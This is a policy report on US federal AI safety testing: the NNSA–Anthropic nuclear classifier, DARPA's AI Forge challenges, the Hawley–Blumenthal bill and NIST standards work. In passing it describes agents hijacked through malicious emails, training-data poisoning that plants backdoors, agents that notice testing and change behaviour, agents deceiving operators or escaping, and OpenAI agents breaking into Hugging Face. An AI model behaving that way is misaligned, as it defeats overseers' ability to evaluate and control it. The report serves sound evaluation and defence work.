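The NNSA began working with Anthropic in April 2024, before the two departments had signed their agreement. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment, looking for ways to get dangerous nuclear information out of them. The two organisations then built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic announced the classifier in 2025.

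Each side had information it could not share. The NNSA had nuclear secrets, and Anthropic had its users' conversations. They got around this as follows:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a level of classification that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
2. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
3. Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, from examples the NNSA had supplied.
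4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the results matched the right labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

The test set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier labelled 96.2% of them correctly. It caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

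These figures also reveal roughly how many prompts of each kind there were. Every error was a missed worrying prompt, so

share of worrying prompts = (100 − 96.2) / (100 − 94.8) = 3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 73%.

If the total was just over 300, about 220 prompts were worrying and about 80 were harmless. The classifier missed about 11 of the 220. It flagged none of the 80 harmless prompts, which is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of such prompts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

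That uncertainty matters because most real users are harmless. As with the trojan detectors, even a low false-alarm rate could produce far more false alarms than real cases.

Anthropic suggested that the test result meant the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions. In use, however, it flagged some harmless conversations about nuclear weapons when events in the Middle East put them in the news. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this, but it did not publish a false-alarm rate for real traffic.

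The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the results on artificial prompts, because nobody had written the red team's attacks to suit the classifier. But the red team's prompts were deliberately worrying, and a careful adversary would try to look harmless. Anthropic also refined the classifier after seeing test results, and it does not describe a final test on withheld examples like the tests NIST ran for speech recognition.

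The classifier detects whether someone is asking about nuclear weapons, so even a perfect one would not show how much a model knows. The NNSA's red team was trying to find out whether the model's answers were dangerous, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the team's findings. Outsiders therefore have to trust the NNSA, much as they once had to trust the NSA about encryption, although the NNSA has no obvious motive to weaken a safeguard against the spread of nuclear weapons.

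Anthropic said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The method could work for other secret subjects if an agency can release warning signs specific enough to be useful.

### The Genesis Mission

The department's largest AI effort, the Genesis Mission, focuses on using AI in science rather than on making AI safe. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025. It brings together 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the national laboratories, according to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. Its goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

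The programme had 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the weapons laboratories, lead 13 projects between them on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, 2026).

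Using a model to propose a better reactor fuel is AI for science, while testing whether the same model would help someone make a weapon is AI safety research. Both need nuclear scientists, and often the same computers, but progress in AI for science does not produce safety research.

NIST announced in August 2026 that it had joined the mission. Its part is also mainly about applying AI. It contributes two centres that it runs with MITRE, to which it says it had committed $20 million. One is working on AI agents for manufacturing, starting with a project to increase drone production tenfold in two years. The other is developing agents that detect cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids and water plants and repair the damage. NIST describes both as two-year sprints.

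The second centre's project is about securing water plants rather than AI agents. An agent with permission to change a plant's network would be an attractive target for hijackers, so somebody should test it before a utility relies on it. CAISI's methods would suit this testing well, though NIST does not mention CAISI in its announcement.

In October 2026 the department announced $159 million for a new round of larger Genesis projects, according to Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*. The 12 projects will together receive about 16 times CAISI's maximum appropriation for 2026. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Darío Gil, who heads the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it. Whether or not he is right, laboratory managers have a strong incentive to assign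 their AI specialists to Genesis projects, because the 2024 agreement provides no money for safety tests.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the Energy Department the main federal tester of advanced AI. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers any system whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would take just over three years to do that many. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

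The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, weights and details of how they trained the system. Anyone who refused, or who released a covered system without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. CAISI cannot require developers to take part, demand these materials or impose fines.

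The department would offer classified tests, including attacks by red teams with the skills of sophisticated real attackers, and give each developer a report. Within 360 days it would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which might include licensing. It would also develop options for dealing with superintelligent AI, up to nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

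The bill requires developers to take part in the tests but sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that had done badly. This makes the bill less strict than its fines make it seem, though that may be reasonable for a programme meant to gather evidence before Congress writes permanent rules.

Some of the bill's definitions are too broad to test against. Loss of control, for example, includes any case in which a system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", which would cover an email assistant that replies in French after its user has asked for English. The department would also have to study harm to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets, subjects in which weapons laboratories have little expertise, and the bill authorises no money for any of this work.

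The bill has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no later action. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, citing recent attacks by AI agents. But Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and Trump had dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

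### Should the department be the lead tester?

Part of Hawley's argument is that testing should be permanent. He told reporters he believes the administration already does some of it informally, and he wants to be sure it continues (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). He is right that informal arrangements are fragile, since the 2024 agreement can end in a month. But Congress could make testing permanent and compulsory at any agency. The better argument for the Energy Department is that its laboratories are used to guarding secrets. If developers must give the government their weights, a weapons laboratory is a safer place to keep them than an ordinary NIST office.

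The main argument against it is also about secrecy. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat who has sponsored a rival bill, wants the Commerce Department to be responsible, "out in the open where the public can see it". *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, presents the two senators' programme as a source of "real transparency". Developers would be transparent to the department, but the bill doesn't require the department to publish any test results. Neither a hospital choosing a model nor a standards body could use a classified report. The NSA is already working on test methods for national security agencies under NSPM-11, so public testing is scarcer than secret testing.

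The department would also have a conflict of interest. It needs AI companies for the Genesis Mission, which has secured billions of dollars in public-private partnerships, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). Under the bill, it would also test those companies' products and enforce penalties against them. The Atomic Energy Commission, one of the department's predecessors, had the same problem because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress split those jobs in 1974. CAISI has a milder conflict, because it promotes American AI but cannot penalize anyone.

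The laboratories also have no clear advantage outside their own subjects. An aide to Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee suggested that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be suited to checking whether agents deceive their operators or escape, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). This resembles the 2024 division, which gave loss of control to Commerce. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the White House to make sure both CAISI and the laboratories could test advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

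Keeping both the laboratories and CAISI as testers is probably the best arrangement. The laboratories would test for nuclear risks and host models for other classified tests, and CAISI would do most of the remaining testing and publish what it could. For this to work, Congress would have to pay for the laboratories' time, and CAISI would need enough staff with clearances to read the results. The departments would also have to decide who runs classified tests for hacking and loss of control, a question they left open in 2024.

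## AI Forge, the joint programme of DARPA, the NSF and CAISI, 2025–2026

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended a research programme "led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency in collaboration with CAISI" and the NSF. The programme would cover *AI interpretability* (why a system produces its outputs), *AI control* (the government's term for techniques that keep a system reliably within human intent) and *adversarial robustness* (a system's ability to keep working correctly while someone attacks it). The Energy Department, whose laboratories test models for nuclear risks, was not one of the partners.

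The White House reasoned that developers often can't explain why a language model gave a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and the model hard to use where lives are at stake (copy of the plan in AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Six weeks before the plan, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) had already called for research on understanding unexpected AI behaviour and preparing for a world with many AI agents.

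In the plan's separate section on evaluation, the White House gave the lead on the science of measuring AI to NIST, the Energy Department, the NSF and "other Federal science agencies". It also told CAISI to hold meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could compare their methods. It did not mention DARPA there, but DARPA's programme has since taken on some of the same work.

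### From the plan to a call for projects

In January 2026, DARPA and the NSF held a workshop for AI Forge to agree on a list of research problems with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. *Frontier AI for National Security*, a set of slides by DARPA's programme manager, Marge (2026), also lists the NSF and NIST as participants. It does not list any universities, although universities were going to do the research.

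On 1 June 2026 DARPA published the resulting list of fifteen challenges, which it plans to revise every six months. The same day it asked universities what they could contribute and gave them three weeks to answer. DARPA expected to fund several projects a year, each lasting up to 12 months and costing between $750,000 and $3 million "or higher", according to its call, *AI Forge Program* (2026). Each university could send only one response, authorised by a senior administrator. Nearly 130 universities responded, according to the programme's web page, DARPA's *AI Forge*.

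DARPA then set up a research forum, which a nonprofit called Riverside Research administers. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, from the company that runs the forum's website, explains how a university gets money:

1. It submits an abstract of up to five pages on one of the challenges.
2. The programme's governing council invites some of the teams to a pitch day.
3. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each.
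4. The team works for twelve months and demonstrates its results to the council.

In the first cycle, a project could cost at most $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads. The largest grant in the NSF's earlier safety programme was also $1.5 million, but it could be spread over four years. AI Forge teams leave cloud computing out of their main budget and separately estimate and justify how much they need, with no fixed ceiling.

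The limit of one abstract per university is harder to defend. A university with strong groups in both interpretability and security has to choose between them, and if it submits two abstracts, the council considers only the first valid one. The rule keeps the number of applications manageable, but it may leave some challenges without a good proposal.

Neither DARPA's call nor the forum's website gives a total budget. Ten projects funded at the first cycle's maximum would cost $15 million, excluding computing costs. That is more than CAISI's appropriation for 2026 and less than 0.4% of DARPA's budget for 2024. By late August 2026, the first cycle had closed to applicants, but the forum listed no active projects. Twelve-month projects would therefore finish in late August 2027 at the earliest, more than two years after the Action Plan.

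### The fifteen challenges

The challenge report, DARPA's *AI Forge*, has five challenges on each subject. Those on interpretability concern what an operator could learn about a system's behaviour:

- *Causal interpretability*: which parts of a model caused a decision, and what will they do in other conditions?
- *Long-running failures*: if an agent fails after hundreds of steps, which earlier step was to blame? Researchers have to work this out without looking inside the model.
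- *Automated explanations*: can software explain a model's behaviour to different kinds of user without inventing plausible but false reasons?
- *Agents*: how did an agent form its goals, make its plans, use its tools and update its memory?
- *Scientific discovery*: how can people check a result when the AI system knows more about the subject than they do?

The control challenges begin from the worry that a system may pursue something other than what people wanted. DARPA's questions are roughly these:

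- Can people verify that a model will follow their intent, and that it will ask for help when it is unsure or the task changes?
- Can they find out where every part of a system came from, including parts that other AI agents wrote, and what has changed since the last version?
- Can they limit what an untrustworthy agent does and what information it passes on, and still get useful work out of it?
- If an agent starts to go wrong, can they correct or stop it quickly without disrupting the mission?
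- Can they predict from tests how it will perform in use?

One of DARPA's adversarial robustness challenges is to build models that can tolerate poisoned training data, because nobody can check everything in a dataset the size of the internet. A small, fixed number of malicious files may be enough to plant a backdoor. The challenge continues the work of IARPA's TrojAI programme, which mostly looked for trojans in finished models, but DARPA also wants training methods that limit the damage. A second challenge deals with attackers who use AI to probe a system thousands of times a second, and a third with groups of agents that must keep working after an enemy has taken over some of them. The last two cover systems that keep learning from new data in the field, and benchmarks for robustness.

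Several of these problems are close to the basic alignment science that no agency is obliged to do. For example, DARPA discusses *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model learns something that works in training but fails badly in new situations. The challenge on scientific discovery covers how to oversee systems that know more than their overseers. But each team has only twelve months and will probably have to start from a finished model.

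By November 2026 DARPA had cut the list to nine challenges under four headings, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. The new heading, *AI assurance*, covers checking scientific results that are beyond human expertise and justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change. A new control challenge covers AI systems that do research and run experiments by themselves. The challenge on robustness benchmarks is no longer listed separately. DARPA may have merged it into the others or decided that someone else should do it.

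### Finding what caused a decision

Most interpretability methods find correlations. Suppose researchers notice that a certain pattern of activity appears inside the email assistant whenever a stranger's email hijacks it. The pattern might make the assistant obey, or it might just reflect the presence of a command in the email, in which case suppressing the pattern would not stop the hijacking.

To tell these apart, researchers can intervene. They run the assistant once on a malicious email and once on a harmless one, and record its internal activity both times. Then they run the malicious email again, but replace the suspicious pattern with the activity recorded at the same place in the harmless run. Suppose the assistant forwards the user's files in 80% of ordinary runs on the malicious email, never on the harmless one, and in 12% of runs after the replacement. The share of the effect that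 the replacement removes is

(80 − 12) / (80 − 0) = 0.85.

This is much better evidence that the pattern matters, but it isn't a full explanation. The replacement may have put the model into a state it would never reach by itself, and a differently worded email might work through another part of the model. The real test is whether the researchers can correctly predict which new emails will hijack the assistant.

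Academics have done such experiments mostly as proofs of concept. DARPA wants methods that operators can use to predict, explain and audit a model's behaviour in important missions. It also wants to know how the mechanisms change while a system is running. A secondary aim is to examine models trained on scientific data for concepts that scientists haven't identified.

Scale is one obstacle, because a frontier model has far too many parts to replace one at a time. Access may be a bigger one, because researchers need to read and change the numbers inside the model, and developers' ordinary cloud services return only its answers. In its first cycle the forum offered models through the cloud and did not support universities that wanted to host them. Unless the companies agree to give more access, teams will have to do this research on models whose weights are public, and their findings may not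 hold for the closed models the military wants to use.

### Predicting performance in the field

DARPA's fifth control challenge is *predictive evaluation for mission assurance*. DARPA sees the main problem as predicting what an agent will do in real use, rather than writing hard tasks. Scores on today's benchmarks don't reliably predict this, and a capable agent may realise that it is being tested and behave differently.

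DARPA therefore wants testers to intervene here too, changing one thing at a time. For an agent that orders spare parts, they might cut its connection halfway through a task, give it two contradictory orders or feed it a false stock report. DARPA also wants the tests to keep changing so that developers can't train on them. The results would go into an *assurance case*, a written argument that a system is fit for a particular use, alongside evidence from monitoring and interpretability.

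DARPA also wants estimates of rare, catastrophic failures, which are very expensive to get from ordinary testing. If an agent fails on a share *p* of tasks, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance at 5% gives a 95% confidence upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*. An agent that passes 3,000 tests in a row could therefore still fail once in every 1,000 tasks, or ten times a day if it handles 10,000 tasks daily. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, and the result would hold only for conditions like those in the tests. Testers need ways to make rare failures more common in the laboratory and then estimate how often they would happen outside it.

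Somebody also has to check the predictions against the agent's actual performance. A team could forecast that an agent will fail on 2% of its tasks, but only the organisation that uses the agent will know the true figure. For a military agent that figure may be secret, so a university could spend a year building a method and never learn whether it worked.

DARPA already funds related research under *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, its programme to find mathematical guarantees of a model's performance. AI Forge's approach is more experimental and concentrates on agents, so the two are different enough to justify funding both. The older programme has not produced its guarantees yet, so it would be surprising if a twelve-month project solved the problem.

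### Measuring resistance to attack

The benchmark challenge follows from a problem in DARPA's earlier GARD programme, where a weak attack could make any defence look good. Suppose attackers who get one try per task hijack assistant A on 2% of tasks and assistant B on 6%. If they get a hundred tries per task and can learn from each, they hijack A on 55% of tasks and B on 15%. A single robustness score would hide the fact that A is safer than B against a casual attacker but much less safe against a determined one. A benchmark therefore has to fix the attacker's knowledge, access and number of attempts, and preferably report results for several combinations.

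DARPA asks for a formal classification of attacks, common measures of performance under adaptive attack, and realistic assumptions about the attacker. It also wants testbeds that turn human red teams' findings into tests that others can repeat, and results good enough for officials to use when deciding whether to certify a system.

A fixed set of attacks is easy to repeat, but it goes out of date as soon as somebody designs a defence around it. Human red teams adapt, but their results are harder to repeat, because two teams will find different weaknesses and the same team may do better on one day than another. An automated attacker with a fixed number of attempts is probably the best compromise, because everyone can run the same program and it still changes its attacks in response to the system it faces. However, its results only apply to attackers about as good as the program.

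### The overlap with CAISI

CAISI has already built an automated attacker of this kind for its hijacking tests. NIST also has a taxonomy of attacks, the Dioptra testbed, and guidance on running evaluations and analysing the scores. DARPA's list of what a robustness benchmark needs therefore closely resembles the work NIST has started. Predictive evaluation also falls within CAISI's remit, because a test that doesn't predict real behaviour is not a valid measure of it.

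Some overlap is useful because DARPA can afford to pay a dozen universities to spend a year on a measurement problem and CAISI can't. If the arrangement works, CAISI will get that research, and the universities will have their work read by people who know what goes wrong in practice. If it doesn't, the government will have two ways of measuring robustness, and vendors will cite whichever makes them look better. An easy precaution would be to require every project that produces a test to report its results as NIST's guidance recommends.

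The published division of labour makes it hard to tell how closely CAISI is involved. The table combines information from Marge's diagram of the programme, the challenge report and the forum's website.

| Partner | What it contributes | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA (lead) and the NSF (co-lead) | Management, base funding and approval of projects | Research on their chosen problems |
| Frontier AI companies | Model credits, computing and scientific advice | Intellectual property, early software, contact with new talent and help with security clearances |
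| Defence and intelligence agencies | Problems, use cases and advice | Demonstrations and prototypes |
| Universities | The research | Funding and access to models |
| Riverside Research | Calls for proposals and subcontracts | Not stated |
| CAISI | Guidance on the challenges | Not stated |

DARPA and the NSF both describe CAISI as a close collaborator, and GovSignals lists it among the programme's government sponsors, along with IARPA, Cyber Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. But CAISI does not appear in Marge's diagram, which shows DARPA and the NSF on the governing council and separate advisory boards for the companies and the security agencies. CAISI is the only partner whose main job is evaluation, yet it has no stated role in choosing which evaluations to fund, though it may have more influence in practice than the slide shows.

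### Who would look after a benchmark

DARPA wants the forum's members to share what the projects produce, and the forum encourages teams to use Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone copy and change the software. If a university team released a good test for hijacking under that licence, CAISI, a company or a foreign government could legally adopt it the day it came out.

Even with a licence in place, someone has to maintain the test by adding new attacks, fixing errors, running it on new models and deciding when it has become too easy. None of the programme's public papers assigns these jobs. Marge's diagram includes shared testing infrastructure but does not show who would run it after the programme ends. GARD's testbed, Armory, was neglected, which suggests that this test could be too.

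Open licensing also conflicts with the need to keep test questions secret. A team could publish the software and withhold the questions, as NIST did in TrojAI, but then someone has to keep the questions safe for years after the twelve-month project ends. NIST is the natural choice, though it would need money to do this. The agreement should be in place before the project starts, because once the project ends the team will have moved on to its next grant.

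DARPA tells frontier developers on the programme's web page that by joining they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. There are good reasons to involve them, since they know their own models best and a test that no developer will run is of little use. But involving them is also a risk, because they would be helping to design the tests that buyers later use to judge their products. The council could reduce this risk by letting companies suggest problems and check for technical errors, while leaving the scoring rules to people who don't sell models.

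### What the national-security framing buys and costs

All fifteen challenges are officially about national security, which gives them an obvious funding advantage. President Trump's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would raise defence spending to nearly $1.5 trillion while cutting federal research, according to The Cipher Brief. The same request would cut the NSF's budget by more than half. An NSF official who wants to fund interpretability research therefore has good reason to do it with DARPA.

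The other advantage is access to computing. Academics rarely have enough to study frontier models properly, and the companies have little reason to provide it to individual professors. Some people who care about alignment also see the programme as a way to get the research used. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, calls it "a crucial step" towards getting alignment research into government and military systems.

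The mission framing narrows the research questions less than one might expect, because most of the challenges would also apply to civilian systems such as an office email assistant. Hijacking, hidden backdoors and misleading explanations are problems for hospitals as well as armies. The framing does affect what DARPA takes for granted. The challenge report holds that the operational benefits of systems that keep learning in the field outweigh the risks, and it calls for research on the security problems. A civilian agency might have asked first whether such systems should learn from live data at all, when an enemy may be supplying it.

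DARPA's measure of success has a similar bias. Its hypothesis is that the research will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. A project showing that no known method could make an agent safe for some task would slow adoption, but it would also be one of the most useful results the programme could produce. The council should be prepared to count it as a success.

Publication restrictions have been a smaller problem so far. The challenge report is unclassified, the licences are open, and the projects have to qualify as fundamental research, which the government normally lets universities publish. DARPA did ask universities whether they could handle classified or controlled information and whether publication restrictions would delay their contracts, though it may only have been gathering information. But teams working on predictive evaluation will probably want realistic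 military data, and the more realistic the data, the harder it will be to publish everything.

The rules on who can take part are stricter than those on papers. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. A foreign researcher on a work visa may be a technical lead but needs approval before taking part in the pitch, and even permanent residents have to file the extra forms. Many AI researchers at American universities are foreign, so the programme will lose some good people and discourage others from applying. Staff of the national laboratories and other federally funded research centres cannot take part. This excludes the Energy Department's nuclear specialists and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, whose testers found weaknesses in some of TrojAI's best detectors.

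One concern is that DARPA will pay universities to repeat what companies do better. DARPA argues in the challenge report that industry gives these problems too little money and attention because they "lack immediate commercial payoff." This is convincing for some of the problems, since few customers outside government need an agent that works across several levels of classification without leaking between them, or one that keeps cooperating with other agents after an enemy has captured half of them.

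The argument is much less convincing for the rest. Every company that sells agents loses customers if strangers can hijack those agents, and OpenAI had its own reason to work on containment after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Better tests, and explanations that users can trust, would also help sell products. DARPA assumes as much when it pitches the programme to companies, since it offers them the intellectual property and early software from the projects.

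A better version of the argument is that the research has benefits, but no single company can keep them to itself. DARPA calls the research *pre-competitive*, meaning that rivals can share it before they compete over products. A reliable way to measure robustness would benefit every developer and buyer, including those who paid nothing for it, so each company has a reason to wait for somebody else to do the work. This is a sound case for public funding, strongest for the measurement research that overlaps with CAISI's. It is weaker for a method that makes one company's model more reliable, because that company can keep the method to itself.

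The eight companies at the workshop could have told DARPA which problems they were already working on, which offers some protection against duplication. But they also had a reason to recommend problems they wanted someone else to pay for. DARPA could check by asking each company, in confidence, what it already spends on a challenge before the council funds a project on it.

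## From research results to voluntary standards, 2025–2026

Even if an AI Forge team builds a good test for agent hijacking, one vendor may use a different test, and another may run this one with a weaker attacker. A hospital that wants to buy an email assistant needs every vendor to run the same test in the same way. A voluntary consensus standard, negotiated in an open standards body, is supposed to make that possible.

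### Steps from a finding to a contract

Suppose researchers find that an assistant that resists a single hijacking attempt often gives in when the attacker can try a hundred times. The finding could reach a contract like this:

1. *Replicated result*: other teams repeat the experiment with different models and attacks. This takes months if it happens at all, since academics get little credit for it.
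2. *Draft guideline*: NIST staff write up a recommended practice, such as reporting the hijacking rate after one, ten and a hundred attempts.
3. *Public comment*: anyone can object. NIST usually allows one to three months.
4. *Final guideline*: NIST revises the text and publishes it, often about a year after the draft.
5. *Submission to a standards body*: a country's standards organisation proposes a project to an international committee, whose members take about three months to vote on starting it.
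6. *Drafting and ballots*: experts from the member countries negotiate the text, and the countries vote on successive versions. This can take three years, and committees can get extensions.
7. *Published standard*: the body issues the text, usually within a few months of the last vote.
8. *Citation*: a buyer writes the standard into a contract, or a legislature writes it into a law.

NIST's part of the process can be fairly quick. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) covered a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any individual. According to its list of publications, NIST released the draft on 11 December 2023, took comments for 45 days and issued the final version on 6 March 2025, almost 15 months after the draft. The first edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks took ten months from its 2023 draft.

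International standards committees are slower. The main one for AI first met in April 2018 and published its basic vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in July 2022. A finding that NIST started writing up today could therefore take four or five years to become an international standard.

### The 1995 law and Circular A-119

The 1995 law on standards discourages federal agencies from bypassing the committees and writing their own tests. The White House budget office explains how to apply the law in Circular A-119, last revised in 2016. An agency that uses a government-only standard in place of a suitable consensus standard must send its reasons to the budget office through NIST.

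The circular also defines a voluntary consensus body. Such a body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, follow fair procedures and hear appeals. Its members must consider objections and reach general agreement, but they need not be unanimous.

A NIST guideline is not a consensus standard under this definition, however many people comment on it, because NIST alone decides which comments to accept. An agency can still put a NIST guideline into a contract now, because the preference for consensus standards applies only where a suitable one exists, and none exists for most tests of AI models. If a suitable consensus standard appears later, the agency would have to switch to it or explain why it did not.

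Government experts can join the committees, but under the circular they should avoid dominating them. This rule is sensible, given that the NSA got its suspect random number generator through a standards committee.

The main international committee on AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission run jointly. Each participating country has one vote. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) casts the US vote, and INCITS/AI, a committee that companies, agencies and other organisations can join for a fee, works out the US position.

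At the main public ballot, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Suppose only participating countries vote, with 21 in favour and 9 against. The draft fails because 30% of the votes are against it, even though 70% are in favour.

A determined minority can therefore force changes, and the easiest change is usually to make the text vaguer. "Report the rate after a hundred attempts" might become "report the rate after an appropriate number of attempts", which would be no use to buyers because any vendor could satisfy it. It is easier to agree on how an organisation should manage its work. The committee's 2023 standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how to run a management system for AI, and a company can follow it without meeting any particular limit on hijacking.

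### Zero drafts

NIST has tried to speed up the standards committees by giving them drafts to start from. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which NIST (2025) describes as preliminary drafts of standards that are "as thorough as possible". NIST picks subjects with existing scientific work, collects opinions, writes the text and submits it to a standards body, which can change any of it.

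One of the pilot's products is an outline for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. *Verification* means checking that a system meets its specification, and *validation* means checking that it suits its intended use. NIST considered comments received by 12 September 2025 for the first full draft and kept those that arrived afterwards for later versions. Organisations could also hold their own listening sessions and send in the results.

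The pilot's main advantage may be access rather than speed. A hospital or a small research group can send NIST a few pages of comments, whereas joining a committee means paying fees and attending meetings for years. The comments also go into the public record.

A zero draft saves limited time, because the committee still has to do some of the writing and all of the voting. A committee that accepted a project at the start of 2026 and took the full three years would publish at the end of 2028. Because people tend to edit what is in front of them, a committee given a nearly finished text may also never ask whether it measures the right thing. NIST would be the expert member whose draft nobody else has time to check, as the NSA once was.

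### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

In February 2026 CAISI started a broader effort on AI agents. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the effort's three parts: supporting industry-led standards, supporting open-source protocols, and researching the security and identity of agents. A protocol is a set of rules that lets different programs work together, so one company's assistant can use another company's calendar.

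The initiative began with requests for public input. NIST set deadlines of 9 March for information about securing agents and 2 April for comments on a concept paper about identity and authorisation, according to its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). It also invited people to sign up for listening sessions on particular industries. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that these sessions were about what stops organisations in sectors such as finance from adopting AI.

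Giving AI assistants their own identities, the subject of the concept paper, is probably the most useful place to start. An email assistant often acts with its user's login, so other services cannot tell whether the user or the assistant is requesting a file. If the assistant had its own identity, the user could let it read messages but not send anything outside the company. A hijacked assistant would still try to obey the attacker, but the server would block anything it tried to send outside the company. This would limit the damage from hijacking without requiring a way to prevent it.

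NIST researches identity for AI agents and develops security tests meant to help protocol designers and to help consumers compare products. The NSF funds work on the protocols through its Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems programme.

Protocols could easily matter more than formal standards, because developers can adopt one within weeks. That speed is also dangerous, because an agent protocol could become popular before anyone has thoroughly tested it against attacks, and it would then be as hard to replace as email. Email's designers gave it no reliable way to check who had sent a message, and engineers have spent decades adding checks to a system that everybody already used.

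### SP 2400-801 and the measurement of uplift

NIST's draft *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801) is open for public comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST. The comment period is 90 days, compared with 39 for the latest draft of the attack taxonomy. If NIST finishes the document as quickly as it did the taxonomy and the privacy guidelines, the final version will appear between September 2027 and February 2028.

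A benchmark measures how well a model answers questions, but the danger often depends on what a person can do with the model. A model that answers hard questions about viruses might still be no help to a beginner in a laboratory, who may fail because of clumsy pipetting. Another might help a great deal despite a mediocre score, by spotting a mistake at the right moment.

Researchers have not settled what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two uses. In AI safety research, uplift means an increase in what people can do because they have AI, with particular attention to whether the increase creates risk. In research on human performance, it means any measurable gain in performance or output. The paper avoids "uplift" as its main term, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always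 support. For example, METR, the independent evaluator, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in the first half of 2025.

#### A worked example

The obvious way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial, the method doctors use to test drugs. Suppose testers recruit 80 beginners and give them a harmless laboratory task that needs some of the same skills as a dangerous one. They assign people to two groups at random, so that the keenest or most skilled do not all end up with the AI. Of the 40 people allowed to use only a search engine, 12 succeed (30%). Of the 40 also allowed to use an AI model, 20 succeed (50%).

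uplift = 50% − 30% = 20 percentage points

standard error = √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.107, or 10.7 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from −1 to 41 points, so the model may have more than doubled the beginners' chances or had no effect. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many people, or 320, each of whom would need laboratory space and supervision.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the number of participants. Suppose 10% of beginners would succeed with no help, 30% with a search engine, 45% with last year's AI model and 50% with the new one. The new model's uplift is 40, 20 or 5 points, depending on the comparison. A regulator asking how much AI has added to the danger needs the 20-point figure. A developer deciding whether to release the new model might reasonably use the 5-point figure, and would certainly prefer to publish it because it is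 the smallest.

#### Trials in practice

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which came out six days after NIST's draft, describes a pilot that compared two AI models. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training a model run faster. METR assigned each of them at random to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight:

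speed-up = 8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

This is the gain from one model to the next. It does not measure how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

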